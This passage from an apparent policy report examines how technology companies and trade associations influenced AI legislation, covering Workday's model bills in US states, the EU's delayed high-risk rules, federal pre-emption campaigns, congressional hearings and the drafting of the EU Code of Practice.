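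Pham and colleagues confirmed five of the six matches and added a bill from Oklahoma. Their total of six is one more than their count for 2024, perhaps because they dated New York's bill to the start of its two-year session. They could not confirm the match in Connecticut, although the bill's sponsor, Maroney, acknowledged having the draft. Either of two choices in their method could have removed the evidence. They analysed only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising his when he spoke to The Record. They also cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around their search terms.

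Illinois had more bills with wording like Workday's than any other state, yet Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance there or in Rhode Island. If that is true, the wording reached both states some other way, most likely through other legislators' bills. A company can therefore affect a bill in a state where it has no record of lobbying.

Workers' advocates objected that the clause would let an employer avoid the rules by stating that its software was not the controlling factor, and that no independent auditor would check. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the clause a "loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday replied that a decision made by an informed person differs from one that AI controls, and that companies' own impact assessments are a proven tool.

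None of the seven bills became law. LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators* lists California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas among the states that now have rules on AI at work. Connecticut's rules came in a later bill, signed in May 2026, which covers tools that are a "substantial factor" in employment decisions. Colorado's amended law applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year*. Legislators in both states kept a threshold but chose a broader one than Workday's. Workday may still have had some influence, since the Connecticut law might have had no threshold without its draft, but the law's drafters could also have thought of one themselves.

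Workday-like bills fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates contributed to the fall. The CWA (2026), a communications workers' union, lists the "Workday Bills" under bad legislation in a guide that also offers its own model. But Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, found that legislators were moving from sweeping AI laws towards narrower ones, which would have reduced the number of such bills even without criticism of Workday.

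### The multistate group of lawmakers

In March 2024 a Workday executive presented the company's proposals to a working group of legislators from many states, chaired by Maroney. A think tank, the Future of Privacy Forum, organised the group's meetings. By that October the group had more than 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). Outside experts could join some sessions, while others were only for lawmakers and their staff. A company that wanted similar laws everywhere could present to legislators from many states at once instead of visiting each capital.

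The Forum, which gets over 90% of its funding from the private sector, described itself as a neutral facilitator and said that the lawmakers set the agenda. It also supplied material that legislators could copy. Its 2024 comparison of state bills, which the Colorado legislature's website hosts, includes tables of definitions and examples of the duties that bills placed on businesses. Two bills with the same definition might therefore both have taken it from the Forum's tables, so a researcher tracing a phrase would have to check those tables as well as Workday's draft.

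The lawmakers planned to publish their own model bills by January 2025. In a letter published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, they added that a model written by some members would not mean the rest endorsed it. Virginia's HB 2094 drew on one of these models and on Colorado's law, according to the National Law Review. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025.

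Industry groups had urged the veto because they thought the bill would stifle innovation. Consumer advocates opposed the bill because of its exemptions, as one of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, explained in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025). Industry's opposition is evidence against the idea that the group simply passed on what companies wanted, though companies could still have narrowed the bill first and then opposed what was left.

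The Forum stopped supporting the group in February 2025, after opponents of state AI laws accused it of importing European-style regulation. The Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied this and pointed out that Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas member of the group's steering committee, had worked on his own AI bill with a different think tank, the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation. Membership of the group is therefore weak evidence of where a member's text came from.

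### The EU's delay to its high-risk rules

European associations mostly ask for changes to an existing text, and their requests are short enough to set out in full. Under the original AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. During 2025, CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to postpone them. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, collects these requests. After the Commission made its proposal, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks, sent its own request, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

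| Text | When the high-risk duties would start |
|---|---|
| CCIA's request, 2025 | At least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards become available |
| DIGITALEUROPE's request, 2025 | At least 12 months after publication of the harmonised standards |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that standards or similar support are ready (12 months for products), and by 2 December 2027 at the latest (2 August 2028 for products) |
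| AFME's request, January 2026 | On a fixed date in December 2027 |
| Amendment in force since July 2026 | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for products) |

The Commission's proposal shared the associations' main idea, a clock that starts when the standards are ready, but gave most systems half the time. The two texts have little wording in common, and the idea is an obvious response to late standards, so the match suggests agreement more than copying.

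The differences affect when the duties for stand-alone systems start. If the standards are ready on 1 January 2027, the duties would start no earlier than 1 January 2028 under DIGITALEUROPE's request, on 1 July 2027 under the Commission's proposal, and on 2 December 2027 under the adopted text. If the standards are ready only on 1 June 2028, the duties would start on 1 June 2029 at the earliest under the request, and on 2 December 2027 under both the proposal and the adopted text. In both cases the adopted text gives companies less time than they first asked for, though only a month less in the first.

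Lawmakers later dropped the clock and kept the final dates, which was closer to what industry had requested. CCIA Europe (2026) had welcomed the new dates in a January paper but objected that the Commission could bring them forward with only six months' notice. AFME had asked for a fixed date in December 2027, which it took from the Commission's proposal. Governments also wanted fixed dates. Denmark supported "definitive deadlines" in written comments that the Council of the EU compiled during the negotiations.

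The rival explanation, which the European Commission and the lawmakers both gave, is that the standards were late. This fits what lawmakers granted, since they postponed the part of the Act that lacked standards. Meta had asked for a pause in the whole Act to allow time for "meaningful reforms", a request that did not depend on standards, and the EU did not agree to it.

Late standards made a delay reasonable but not unavoidable. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the duties could legally have applied without them. Lawmakers could also have chosen a delay shorter than 16 months. They would probably have postponed the duties even if no association had asked, and lobbying is more likely to have affected the length and form of the delay. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) says it had led industry's calls for simplification since early 2025, but that does not show that its campaign influenced the outcome.

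Another change in the Commission's proposal is better evidence of influence. Under the original Act, a company could decide that its system was not high-risk even though it belonged to a listed category, but it had to register the system in a public database. DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to abolish registration. Dot Europe, an association of online companies, asked it to drop registration specifically for these exempted systems and named the relevant article. The Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that required them to be registered. Late standards cannot explain this change, although the Commission might have proposed it anyway to reduce paperwork.

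Sometimes the wording suggests a different source from the one alleged. Alongside the AI amendments, the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who "abuse" the right to obtain their own data. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl link this to a Google paper, but Google had suggested an exception for requests that need "disproportionate effort", which is a different test. The German government had asked for an exception for abuse. Google had lobbied that government and may have encouraged its request, but the Commission's text matches Germany's request better than Google's.

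### The campaign to override state AI laws

Workday told Maryland lawmakers that states needed a common model so that regulation would not "collapse under its own weight". Companies that object to differing state laws can also ask Congress to override (pre-empt) them. Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group, describes industry's concern that different state rules would make compliance unworkable.

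In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and members of the multistate group prepared an open letter against it. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reports that one member, the Virginia delegate Michelle Maldonado, said the proposal seemed to be part of a concerted industry effort to stop state bills. This was her impression, and testing it would require comparing the House's text with an association's draft from before May 2025.

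The House passed the ban as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. That November, Republican lawmakers again sought support for a similar ban, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but Congress did not pass one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes later attempts, which have taken other forms.

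| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ban in the House budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order | Justice Department challenges state laws in court; states with "onerous" laws lose some federal broadband money | In force |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's draft policy statement | State laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
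| 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | No new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Before Congress, with a rewrite under way |

In Congress, the request has become much narrower. The 2025 ban covered state AI laws in general for ten years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft from the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws for three years. Their bill is limited to developers and to three subjects, which are central to California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models. In November 2026 Trahan called for a version under which stricter state laws would survive. If Congress adopts that version, the law will be called pre-emption but will prevent little of what companies object to, and a researcher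 who recorded only whether pre-emption had passed would count it as a win for the campaign.

The campaign may also have had effects without any federal statute. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC, which opposes pre-emption, complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but federal pressure is at most part of the explanation, because Colorado's legislators were already considering amendments and delays in spring 2025, months before the executive order.

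### Why failed requests have to be counted

Campaigners and journalists usually start with a change in the law and then look for a lobbyist who wanted it, which leaves out the requests that failed. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (January 2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that seven of eight proposed changes closely matched the positions of large technology companies. The eighth, a looser rule on automated decisions, owed more to insurers. These figures cover only the eight changes the two groups chose to trace, so they do not show what share of the companies' requests the Commission accepted.

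Suppose the companies made 40 requests and the Commission accepted seven, a success rate of 17.5%. If consumer groups also got seven of 40, the two sides would have done equally well, but an article covering only one side's successes would make that side look powerful. A fair comparison would also allow for how much each side asked for, since a group that asks only for what officials already intend to do can succeed every time.

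Workday's campaign also looks less successful when failures are counted. None of the seven bills from 2024 became law, and in Maryland, where Workday also lobbied, no legislator introduced a bill. The Record called the campaign successful because Workday's language had appeared in bill after bill, and by that measure it was.

Across the three cases, matching text and a participant's confirmation are evidence of influence on three proposed state laws, in California, Connecticut and Washington. The EU's proposed change to registration is a weaker example, because nobody involved has confirmed where it came from. For laws that governments adopted, none of the comparisons shows whether governments were influenced or already agreed. The EU's delay matches what associations wanted but has a good alternative explanation, and the adopted state laws use different wording from Workday's.

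These cases are too few and too famous to give a rate for AI rules in general. A better starting point is the detailed set of recommendations on the AI Act that DIGITALEUROPE published in June 2025, five months before the Commission's proposal. A researcher could mark each recommendation as adopted, partly adopted or refused, do the same for a consumer or safety group's list from that year, and then compare the two sides' success on requests that officials had given no earlier sign of accepting.

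## What insiders and press reports say about which proposals look reasonable

Comparing texts misses ideas that nobody drafted because officials already considered them unrealistic. Evidence about these ideas has to come from people who took part in the discussions or from researchers who studied hearings and news reports.

### What 17 policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. They found experts at government and civil society organisations, on published lists of AI specialists, and through Google searches and people they knew. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

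Two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers and ten with people from civil society, four of them in Europe. Eight interviewees worked at think tanks, and none at a trade association or lobbying firm. RAND, which carried out the study, is itself a think tank.

The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

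| Method | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing only the favourable parts | 9 |
| Status | Relying on executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
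| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

These numbers are counts of interviews, so they do not measure how often companies use a method or how well it works. An expert who had seen agenda-setting once counts as much as one who sees it every week. Showing interviewees a list probably raised the counts. The categories also overlap, since an association that persuades officials to discuss a different problem is doing both advocacy and agenda-setting. The low count for information overload is only weak evidence against Wagner's theory, because the theory is about agencies writing detailed rules, and American agencies had written few AI rules by early 2024.

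The experts reported that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, and that large companies may have more control over an association's decisions than small ones. One called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to industry. That consensus may be only the minimum that all of an association's members could accept.

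The experts said less about think tanks, perhaps because many of them worked at one. In their view, think tanks could face the same pressures as universities, where companies can support people who already share their views. This matches the earlier account of corporate funding.

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as Stigler's theory predicts, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a single model can cost a billion dollars.

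### What 100 news stories contain

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 news articles for reports of industry influence. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, political donations, exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring existing laws. Two researchers read each article and labelled the mechanisms it described, finding 249 instances in total. They also recorded "narratives", their term for the arguments that the articles reported in support of industry's position.

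The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had shared among themselves and deliberately built from stories about regulation and capture. For the other 75, they searched Google News for the periods around the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The search produced 24,629 results, from which they kept only Reuters stories with certain words in the headline. They then chose 181 that looked relevant and sampled 75 of those.

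| What the article contained | Hand-picked set (25) | Reuters sample (75) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 10 (40%) | 2 (3%) | 12% |
| Officials moving to industry, or the reverse | 6 (24%) | 4 (5%) | 10% |
| Any narrative | 13 (52%) | 36 (48%) | 49% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 6 (24%) | 10 (13%) | 16% |
| "Red tape" | 7 (28%) | 8 (11%) | 15% |
| "Competitiveness" | 6 (24%) | 6 (8%) | 12% |

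"National interest", which includes warnings about losing an AI race, was the third most common narrative, between "red tape" and "competitiveness".

The combined figure for lobbying, 12%, is not representative of either set and depends on how many articles came from each. With 75 hand-picked articles and 25 from Reuters, it would have been about 31%. The Reuters figure is the better guide to ordinary news coverage, but it does not mean that lobbying is rare, since a news agency has little reason to report most of the meetings listed in EU records.

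The figure for narratives in general is nearly the same whichever set of stories is used. "Regulation stifles innovation" is the most common narrative in the Reuters sample, but it appears in only about one story in eight there. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 stories published around four events but omits that the researchers picked a quarter of them in a different way.

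The labels are uncertain. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. Exact agreement would be hard with 27 mechanisms to choose from and two or three in a typical article, but for the 35 articles with no overlap, the final labels depended entirely on the discussion. The readers dropped any label they could not agree on, so 249 is a cautious total, though another pair might have reached a different one.

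Some definitions also assume the conclusion. One mechanism, "government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat positions industry favours while ignoring or playing down other approaches. A minister who had considered the alternatives and rejected them could easily get this label, because short news stories seldom include her reasoning. Other mechanisms, such as breaking copyright or privacy law, may be serious wrongdoing without influencing any rule.

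The researchers found at least one mechanism of capture in 64 of the 75 Reuters stories (85%). Their headline filter, which included names such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, favoured stories about large companies. Even so, with a rate this high, they were probably also counting ordinary politics as capture. Birhane and her co-authors describe capture as an emergency, but state that they did not try to measure how common it is or what causes it.

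### Naming the problem and listing the options

Both studies suggest that framing matters, but neither shows in detail how it changes officials' view of a proposal. Whoever first defines the problem determines what a solution has to achieve. Mandatory testing is a solution with drawbacks if the problem is that AI systems may harm people. But if the problem is that Europe is falling behind the United States and China, testing makes it worse, and its supporters have to defend themselves before they can explain the proposal.

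According to SOMO, a leaked Google memo set out a plan to "reset the political narrative" on the EU's proposed Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms. The plan was to enlist academics and think tanks and to present the proposals as a threat to consumers and businesses. Campaigners wanted to ban advertising that relies on tracking people online, which they saw as a privacy problem. Companies and associations described it as a question of innovation and of small firms' ability to find customers. Lawmakers dropped the full ban, which SOMO attributes to their fear of seeming hostile to innovation or small business. The EU still passed both laws, so the framing may have weakened the rules but did not prevent them.

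Once officials have settled on a problem, they compare ways of dealing with it, and a proposal looks moderate or extreme depending on the other options. If an official who knows little about AI tends to choose the middle option, the other options affect which proposal that official chooses.

| Options under discussion | Middle option | How mandatory testing looks |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules, voluntary code, mandatory testing, licensing, pause in development | Mandatory testing | Moderate |
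| No new rules, voluntary code, mandatory testing | Voluntary code | The strictest choice |
| Cancel existing rules, no new rules, voluntary code | No new rules | Nobody mentions it |

Mandatory testing would cost and achieve the same in all three cases. An intermediary that opposes it can therefore make it look more extreme without criticising it, by keeping stricter ideas off the list or adding a milder one. Campaigners can make testing look more moderate by keeping a pause under discussion.

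Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At the second, its chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of that day's witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter asking for a pause of at least six months. By predicting that a pause wouldn't happen, Blumenthal removed the option without anyone having to argue that it was a bad one.

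At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that institutions could adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that the comparison leaves out building such a system more slowly or not at all. Comparing gradual release with a secret launch makes it sound sensible, and it is what OpenAI already wanted to do.

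A new label can also make a familiar proposal look worrying. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. Standards are usually among the mildest forms of AI governance, and companies often help write them. If lawmakers treat them as regulation, a law requiring tests looks even more drastic.

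*AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (Axios, 2025) reports that the mood in Congress had shifted towards little or no regulation in the two years since Altman asked it to regulate AI. Altman told senators that some policy was good but that "it's easy for it to go too far". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a commentary on the community site LessWrong, accused him of opposing all meaningful regulation. Industry's arguments may have helped to cause the shift, but Republicans had also taken control of the Senate and the White House in January 2025, and the hearings alone don't show how much each contributed.

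Waiting for more evidence nearly always sounds moderate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that opponents of regulation in other industries used calls for more evidence to delay rules until long after they were needed, and that AI companies produce much of the research that officials would be waiting for. Many people who ask for more evidence are sincere, and asking what evidence would satisfy them is a reasonable way to tell who is.

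### Who appears as an expert

Officials learn which options are realistic partly from the people they invite to explain the subject. Leach writes that the witnesses at the six hearings "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. In her text she counts ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. There she classes eight as technology industry only, and another five as combining past or present industry ties with other work. Industry's share is therefore 38%, or 62% if those five are included. One of the five is Bengio, who had asked for the pause, so industry ties don't reliably indicate what a witness wanted.

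No technology trade association testified at any of these hearings. The companies sent their own executives, and the only two association witnesses represented news publishers and broadcasters. Some later committees relied more on intermediaries. At a House hearing in September 2025 on overriding state AI laws, the Republicans' witnesses came from the think tanks R Street and the Stimson Center and from the University of Texas, and argued that state rules could stifle innovation, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). The four witnesses at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from a technology trade association, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and AI Now, a research institute critical of large technology companies. The hearing's full title included "Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance", so the committee had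 defined the problem before the witnesses spoke.

Leach mainly argues that industry witnesses supply ideas about AI and senators adopt them. The order of events supports this in one case. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. If this happens often, officials could become more optimistic than the companies' own testimony justifies.

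In other cases, senators voiced an idea before the witnesses did. Nvidia executive William Dally told the third hearing that the AI "genie" was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Senator Chris Coons also worried at the first hearing about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party, before either of the witnesses whom Leach quotes on international rivalry had testified. Senators may have brought these ideas with them. They could have heard them earlier from lobbyists, but the transcripts can't show that. Leach also chose representative quotations and did not count how often each idea came up, so the study shows that the ideas were present but not how common they were.

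Journalists also choose which experts to quote. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles in which companies were by far the most quoted sources on AI, and no civil society voice was among the 25 most quoted people or organisations. In another study, 67% of the New York Times's quotations came from people at technology companies and 6% from civil society. The press also tended to call industry insiders "experts" and their critics "sceptics". Readers who see a proposal for stricter testing only in a quotation from a "sceptic" may assume it is a minority view, even if most specialists support it.

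Who gets consulted also matters when governments commission advice. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness for the European Commission in 2024 and cited the AI Act as an example of over-regulation. According to SOMO, Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies, but from only one consumer organisation. Much of the report was about industrial policy, so consulting mainly companies made some sense, but its criticism of the AI Act also carried Draghi's authority.

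### When repetition looks like agreement

SOMO describes how organisations with the same funders repeated one argument in the debates on the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Before the Commission had published either proposal, the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, released a Google-funded report predicting that the new rules would eliminate two million jobs and reduce GDP by €85 billion. A former chief competition economist at the Commission disputed the figures. Economic consultancies later made the same argument as the think tank.

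| Author | Who paid | Date | Main warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxera, two reports | Amazon | November 2020 and May 2021 | Less innovation in Europe |
| Oxera | CCIA | May 2021 | Slower growth of the digital economy |
| Compass Lexecon | Google | June 2021 | A chilling effect on innovation |
| Copenhagen Economics | Google | June 2021 | A loss of €76 billion to €106 billion of GDP a year |

Including the think tank's report, four organisations produced six publications. Two companies and an association they both belong to paid for all of them. Oxera told SOMO that its conclusions reflected its own assessment and not the views of any company. That may be true of every author on the list, but an official would still be wrong to count the publications as six separate opinions, for the reason given in the earlier example of endorsements that share a sponsor.

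People seem to easily mistake repetition for independent agreement. *The Illusion of Consensus* describes four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when several sources had taken it from a single original source as when the sources were independent. Lawmakers who know the lobbyists involved may be more careful than the participants, but they also have less time, and the reports rarely come with a list of who paid for each.

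### Whether the argument is true

Officials may also accept the industry's framing because parts of it are true. Rules do cost money, even though the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act was wrong. Dickinson, a law professor, argues that early rules can lock in a technology's first designs and discourage experiments. Ball points out that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, any of whom might press a regulator to hold it back. Calling a rule a threat to innovation could then be accurate. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) defends the AI Act but acknowledges that some scholars consider the Act's risk categories too rigid.

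The claim that some rules delay some useful products is easy to defend. Lobbyists can move unnoticed from that claim to the much stronger one that any serious rule means losing to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) tests the stronger claim by examining whether a lead in AI lasts, whether regulation impedes innovation, and whether removing regulation improves national security. It concludes that abandoning oversight for speed undermines the security that deregulation is supposed to protect. The dispute also shows how a citation can leave out the source's own argument. At one of the hearings Leach studied, the head of an AI company cited the law professor Anu Bradford's comparison of Chinese, European and American regulation to support his warning against a state-driven approach. Bradford has separately called the choice between digital regulation and innovation a false one.

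Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent does not distinguish capture from persuasion. An association that sets out to convince officials with a sound argument also acts intentionally, but it has not captured them if the public ends up with a better rule. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how officials reached their view and what would change it.

| What to examine | If the evidence persuaded officials | If access and repetition did the work |
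|---|---|---|
| Their response when someone refutes a claim | They stop using it | They keep it, or find another reason for the same conclusion |
| The standard of proof | The same for claims about benefits and harms | Stricter for claims that would justify regulation |
| The same argument from a critic of the industry | They take it equally seriously | They ignore it |
| Internal papers | Strict options appear, with reasons for rejecting them | Strict options disappear without explanation |

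At a hearing, Russell estimated that AI able to match human abilities in general would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, more than 200 times the value of the American stock market, without explaining how he had arrived at the figure. A committee that accepts such a number but demands proof of every harm is holding the two sides to different standards. But the most extravagant claim about AI's benefits came from Russell, a professor who had asked for a pause, not from a company.

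It would also help to compare how views change over time among officials whom associations lobbied and officials whom they did not. Suppose the share who call innovation their main concern rises from 30% to 60% among the lobbied officials, and from 30% to 50% among the others. Lobbying then explains at most 10 of the 30 points, because the share rose by 20 points without it. Even 10 points could be too high if associations chose officials who were already coming to share their view, as we would expect from Hall and Deardorff's theory.

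The Commission's impact assessments are probably the best available source on policy options, since they compare policies and give reasons for preferring one. A researcher could check them against earlier drafts, then interview officials and association staff separately about each option missing from the final version.

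## Whether safety-focused proposals gain or lose access

People who want strict rules for advanced AI have had opportunities to make their case. Safety researchers helped write the EU's Code of Practice, a philanthropic funder has paid for AI policy fellows in Washington, and campaign groups sponsored two of California's best-known AI bills. Despite this access, their strictest proposals were often dropped before the texts became final.

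Groups critical of the AI industry also have different priorities. Safety-focused groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, mainly want to prevent the most advanced models from causing severe harm, for example by helping people build weapons. Rights-focused groups, such as the free-expression organisation Article 19, are more concerned with discrimination, privacy and damage to democracy. Some people care about both, but officials have treated the two sets of proposals differently.

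### Who could speak while experts drafted the Code

In January 2025 Google told the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders" in the drafting of the Code of Practice. This was true by headcount, since the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations and only about 30 to 50 of them were developers.

Those developers also had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees.

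The other 350 or so organisations mostly attended large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments. The European Writers Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Organisers had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops, but insiders said the minutes never arrived.

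Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission denied favouring anyone. According to Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a spokesperson said that all participants had equal opportunities and used "the same channels". That may be true of the plenary meetings and written comments, but it is hard to reconcile with workshops that only one group could attend. A better defence would be that developers had to carry out the measures and might not discuss their security or testing openly in front of competitors. That would justify separate workshops, but not the missing minutes. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI safety, thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require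 the Commission to include civil society.

Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end of the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Their opinion piece cites no document for this, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, a think tank with its own interest in a strong Code. But Torchio and Goodgeri also heard from experts in the working groups that the Commission became less open around the time of the third draft. They still thought that it had run most of the process skilfully.

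Companies had another advantage, which changing who had a seat in the drafting would not have removed. The Code is voluntary, and it would have been an embarrassment if no large developer had signed. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. One civil society participant thought the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Reporters Without Borders also walked out, but it had no comparable leverage because the Code's success did not depend on its signature. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was not using all its leverage, because it could give the Code general validity without the companies' signatures.

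Safety researchers helped with the drafting, a kind of access that developers lacked. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. They took part as individual experts, so neither role would appear in a lobbying register. Safety-focused ideas therefore had informed advocates among the drafters even when safety-focused organisations could take part only in the plenaries. Rights-focused groups depended more on those plenaries.

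### What reached the Code

The difference is clearest in the list of risks that developers must assess. The first draft named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second kept nuclear risks and loss of human oversight mandatory but placed broader risks to fundamental rights in an optional list of "additional risks for consideration".

Google and Microsoft then asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" optional too. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the third draft did so. This is more plausible than Torchio and Goodgeri's dating of the change to the second draft, which would mean the companies were asking for something they already had. The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or shared a writer, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters may already have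 been narrowing the list to risks specific to the most capable models.

The final Safety and Security chapter abandoned the two tiers, which Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed, but kept part of the ranking in another form. Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more say over whether these count as systemic. Torchio and Goodgeri still want the AI Office to add discrimination to the list.

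Their brief, written with help from experts at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, is also a reasonable guide to what safety-minded think tanks wanted from the chapter. It appeared ten weeks after the final Code, so it doesn't prove that they made each request during the drafting.

| What the brief valued or requested | What the final chapter contains |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk | Kept, with an exception for models "similarly safe" to ones that already comply |
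| Public information about risk assessments | Kept, as summaries |
| Deadlines for reporting serious incidents | Kept |
| Risk reports to the AI Office before release | Full reports due only at release |
| Measures against risks from models still in development or in internal use | Largely absent |
| Protection for whistleblowers | In the third draft, then removed |

Half of these requests were adopted. Most of the others concern what happens inside a company before release, when a regulator could still prevent harm and the company would least want outside interference.

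Safety-focused groups may also have succeeded partly because companies put more effort into opposing the copyright rules. An AI governance specialist at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Several large developers already tested their models for dangerous capabilities and brought in outside testers, so those duties changed their business less than a limit on training data would have.

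### Fellowships and think tanks in Washington

Safety-focused groups in the United States have relied more on funding people than on attending consultations. Their largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows who work on AI and other technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

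In October 2023 Politico described these fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers. The critics it interviewed mainly objected that staff worried about distant catastrophes might draw lawmakers away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also objected that the policies this network favoured, especially licences for advanced models, might protect the leading AI companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had financial and personal links to some of those companies, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

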